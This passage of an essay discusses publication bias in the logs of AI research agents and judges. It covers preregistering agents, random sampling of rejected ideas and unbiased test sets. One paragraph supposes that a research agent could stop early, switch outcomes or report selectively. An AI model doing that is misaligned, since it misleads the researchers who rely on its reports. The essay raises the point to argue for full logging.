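Lee also expects D to do better than C, and would vary the number of failure records from 10 to 200 to see how much each addition helps.

The design needs some changes before it could settle much. Lee's main measure, the area under the ROC curve, depends only on how well a model ranks the trials, so it would miss the optimism that a uniform filter causes. It would be better to compare the average prediction with the actual success rate. Predictions for failed trials aren't enough on their own, because if 30% of trials succeed, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated yet gives every failed trial a 30% chance. The trials should also have ended after the models' training cutoff, so that the results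 can't be in the training data. A trial that finished but never reported has no outcome to score, so using only trials with results would apply the filter to the test set too.

Even clear evidence that models are optimistic wouldn't show that publication bias caused the optimism. As a follow-up, Lee sensibly suggests checking whether models are more optimistic about the medical fields whose literature is more biased.

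### Objections to publishing every failure

Lee doesn't want researchers to publish every unsuccessful attempt, and warns that a flood of low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of reporting. Reviewers are already overloaded. According to figures Lee cites, submissions to the ICLR conference rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. A computation may fail to converge only because its settings were poorly chosen, and a reviewer could spend an hour finding that out.

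This objection is strong for journals but weaker for training data, because a model can read a million short records and a developer can discard crashes automatically. But whoever removes uninformative failures has to apply the same rule to successes. A curator who requires runs with three random seeds to accept a failure but only one to accept a success reintroduces publication bias. It would be safest to set the rule before seeing any results.

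Incentives are harder to deal with. Writing up a failure takes time and earns little credit, and Lee says the pressure on researchers won't change unless hiring and promotion committees start to count such work. Lee also mentions intellectual property and the risk of helping competitors, but doesn't offer a solution to either. Most researchers in the TESS study didn't write up their null results even though their studies were finished and paid for, so a place to publish failures probably won't bring in many on its own.

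### Agents that register their own experiments

An agent can write a plan and record a result in seconds, which saves people most of the effort. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) directed an agent to test whether ideas from solid-state physics could make language models smaller. Before each pilot experiment, the agent committed its predictions to a public code repository, which recorded the date. An idea passed only if its effect exceeded the noise by three standard deviations across at least three random seeds. Every finished study went into a catalogue whose entries nobody may delete.

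The catalogue holds 18 concluded studies, of which 17 are negative. A judge trained on it would learn very different odds of success from one trained on the fluid-flow papers, 93% of which claimed a win. However, the catalogue covers one programme built around one family of ideas, so its 18 studies can't give a success rate for anything broader. The failures also took little time, about 4.4 hours in total for the five studies that Lu reports in full, and a researcher would normally forget such results.

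The record still depended on human care. Lu had designed a program to block any paper without an earlier preregistration, but later discovered that it wasn't connected and found no evidence that it ever had been. The dates in the repository were the only protection. Lu also found that some measurements had included padding, the meaningless filler at the end of short texts. Removing it reduced one correlation from 0.52 to 0.05, so a check that had passed became a null result. A log should therefore keep the raw outputs along with the verdict, so that somebody can correct the verdict later.

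*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about studies that use AI agents as participants. Researchers can stop collecting data when the result looks good, switch outcomes or report selectively. A research agent could do the same in its own experiments, much faster than a person. If it logs every run, a reader can at least see how many attempts came before the one it reported.

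### Choosing experiments with a log

Foster and colleagues show what an agent can gain from its own record without any training. At each step, their agent writes 15 candidate programs by modifying the program with the best validation score so far, so the programs form a tree. A language model picks one candidate to run; without it, the agent would pick at random. Before choosing, the model sees earlier programs and their scores, including programs that scored badly but not those that were too buggy to run.

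The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the candidates and chooses among them, so any improvement comes from the choice rather than from a stronger model. The guided agent reached the unguided agent's 24-hour score of 0.684 after 14.9 hours and finished at 0.711. The unguided agent took about 1.6 times as long to reach 0.684.

The variant with pilot experiments usually runs them on part of the data or with fewer passes through it. It gets about five minutes for each decision but is told it has 45, because otherwise it tended to stop early. The pilots use up the agent's own time, so this variant starts slowly. It later moves ahead, reaching 0.684 after 15.5 hours and finishing at 0.729.

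The gains are modest. A randomly chosen run with either variant beats one without it about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%. Foster and colleagues tested one agent design with one model, so other agents may benefit more or less.

Their separate accuracy tests suggest that the scores of earlier programs help the model choose. It chose better when it was given more of the tree. It was right 81% of the time when its written reasoning cited five or more earlier scores, and 65% when it cited none. Accuracy was slightly lower when the reasoning included remarks about a program's architecture. The pattern fits the idea that recorded outcomes are better evidence than general impressions, though the pairs with a rich history may simply have been easier.

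### How a search filters its own log

Those accuracy tests used the logs of earlier searches. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that these logs are biased, because a program that starts well gets more descendants and so more chances to receive the label.

In an extreme case, two programs are equally promising, but one gets a lucky first score, so the agent writes 19 descendants for it and one for the other. If all 20 descendants are equally likely to score highest, the lucky program will be labeled the better one 95% of the time. A judge trained on many such pairs would learn to predict which programs start well rather than which have long-term promise.

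The same bias may exaggerate the benefit of the pilot experiments. The model picked the labelled winner 78.5% of the time with five-minute pilots, while GPT-5 did so 64.7% of the time from reading alone. Pilots measure early performance, which the search also rewarded, so some of that 14-point lead could come from how the winners were labelled. Foster and colleagues base their main claims on the improvement in the agent's final scores, which doesn't have this problem.

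Adding a judge makes the log even more selective. If the judge picks one of 15 candidates for the agent to run, the log has no outcomes for the other 14. The same selective labels problem arises in bail decisions, but here researchers can run the rejected candidates later. Foster and colleagues scored all 15 candidates at each step afterward to measure how good the choices had been. Such data would be much better for training and testing judges than the agent's usual log.

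### Running a random share of the rejected ideas

Running every idea would defeat the purpose of having a judge, but running a small random sample is feasible. For example, an agent that has 10,000 ideas and can run 1,000 of them could run the 950 that the judge rates highest and use the remaining 50 runs, or 5% of the total, on ideas drawn at random from the other 9,050.

If 30% of the judge's picks work and 10% of the rejected ideas do, the random runs produce about five successes where 50 more picks would have produced 15. The agent ends up with 290 successes instead of 300. In return, it gets an estimate of how often rejected ideas work:

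| Successes in 50 random runs | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 15 | 30% | 19% to 44% |

These intervals are wide, but narrow enough to catch a serious mistake. In the running example, the judge prefers kind A, which works 10% of the time, and rejects kind B, which works 30% of the time. Fifty random runs of kind B would give ten or more successes about 96% of the time. If kind B really worked only 10% of the time, the chance of that would be about 2.5%. In this example, the random runs would also produce more successes than the same number of runs of kind A, on average 15 rather than five.

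The agent should also record the chance that each idea had of being run. The 50 random runs were drawn from 9,050 rejected ideas, so each stands for 181 of them. Counting the 285 successes among the judge's picks once each and the five random successes 181 times each gives 1,190 successes among the 10,000 ideas, or about 12%. Ignoring the probabilities would give 290 successes in 1,000 runs, or 29%. The arithmetic is the same as in weighting published papers, but nobody has to guess the weights because the agent set them.

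Fifty runs are too few to estimate success rates for many separate kinds of idea. If the agent splits them among ten kinds, each kind gets five, and one success in five is compatible with any rate from 4% to 62%. Pooling runs across projects would help, because 20 projects that each set aside 50 runs would have 1,000 in total, enough to measure a 10% success rate to within about two percentage points. Fifty random runs are also a poor way to find rare excellent ideas. If one rejected idea in 100 is excellent, the runs have only a 39% chance of including one.

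Random choice also fails if the agent then treats the ideas differently. An agent that debugs its favourites five times but gives up on the randomly chosen ideas after one crash will find that rejected ideas rarely work. Both groups need the same number of repair attempts and the same tuning. In a search like that of Foster and colleagues, they also need the same number of descendants. An idea with four descendants takes five runs, so 50 runs cover only ten ideas.

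The agent can give promising rejects a better chance of being run than hopeless ones, as long as it records the chances and none of them is zero. It also has to record the ideas it discards before the judge sees them. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, observes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short decision record as they work. For an idea judge, the most useful entries would be the rejected ideas, the judge's scores and the chance each idea had of being run.

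### An unfiltered test set

Developers should keep some of these results out of training and use them to test the judge. A test set made from published papers has the same selection bias as the training data, and one made from ideas an agent selected has the same bias as the judge. To avoid both, developers should draw ideas at random from the whole pool before the judge scores any, run them all with equal effort, and include crashes and ties in the results.

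Such a test needs more than 50 ideas. If a judge is right on 65% of 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from many weaker judges. With 400 pairs, the margin is just under five points. That takes 800 runs if every idea appears in only one pair, and about half as many if each new idea is compared with the same baseline. At nine hours a run, the longest time mentioned earlier for a competition task, 800 runs would take 7,200 hours of computing. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but many university groups couldn't.

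The test set will also go out of date. As the generator improves or changes direction, its ideas will stop resembling those in the set, so developers would have to add new random draws from time to time. If developers publish the outcomes, later models may train on them. They could instead publish only the ideas and keep the outcomes on a private server that scores submitted predictions.

### Who holds the logs

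The largest logs probably belong to companies that run research agents at scale. Foster and colleagues developed their method using pairs from 40 unreleased tasks at Meta. Feuer (2026) says in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other new laboratories buy closed datasets and build private systems. Recht (2026) argues in *The World Is Something We Make* that machine learning advanced through shared code, tasks and benchmarks, then turned towards closed development when large language models arrived.

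Laboratories have good commercial reasons to keep failures private. A rival who reads their logs can learn what they are working on and avoid paying to repeat their failed experiments. The logs can also contain private code and data. As a result, the laboratories with the best records can use them to correct their own judges, while everyone else keeps training on papers.

A laboratory could still share less revealing data by publishing, for each broad kind of idea, how many its agent proposed, how many it picked at random to run and how many of those worked. These counts would disclose no code and few plans, and outside developers could check their own judges against the success rates. The counts would be less useful for training a judge to choose between two ideas of the same kind, which requires the descriptions and the individual results.
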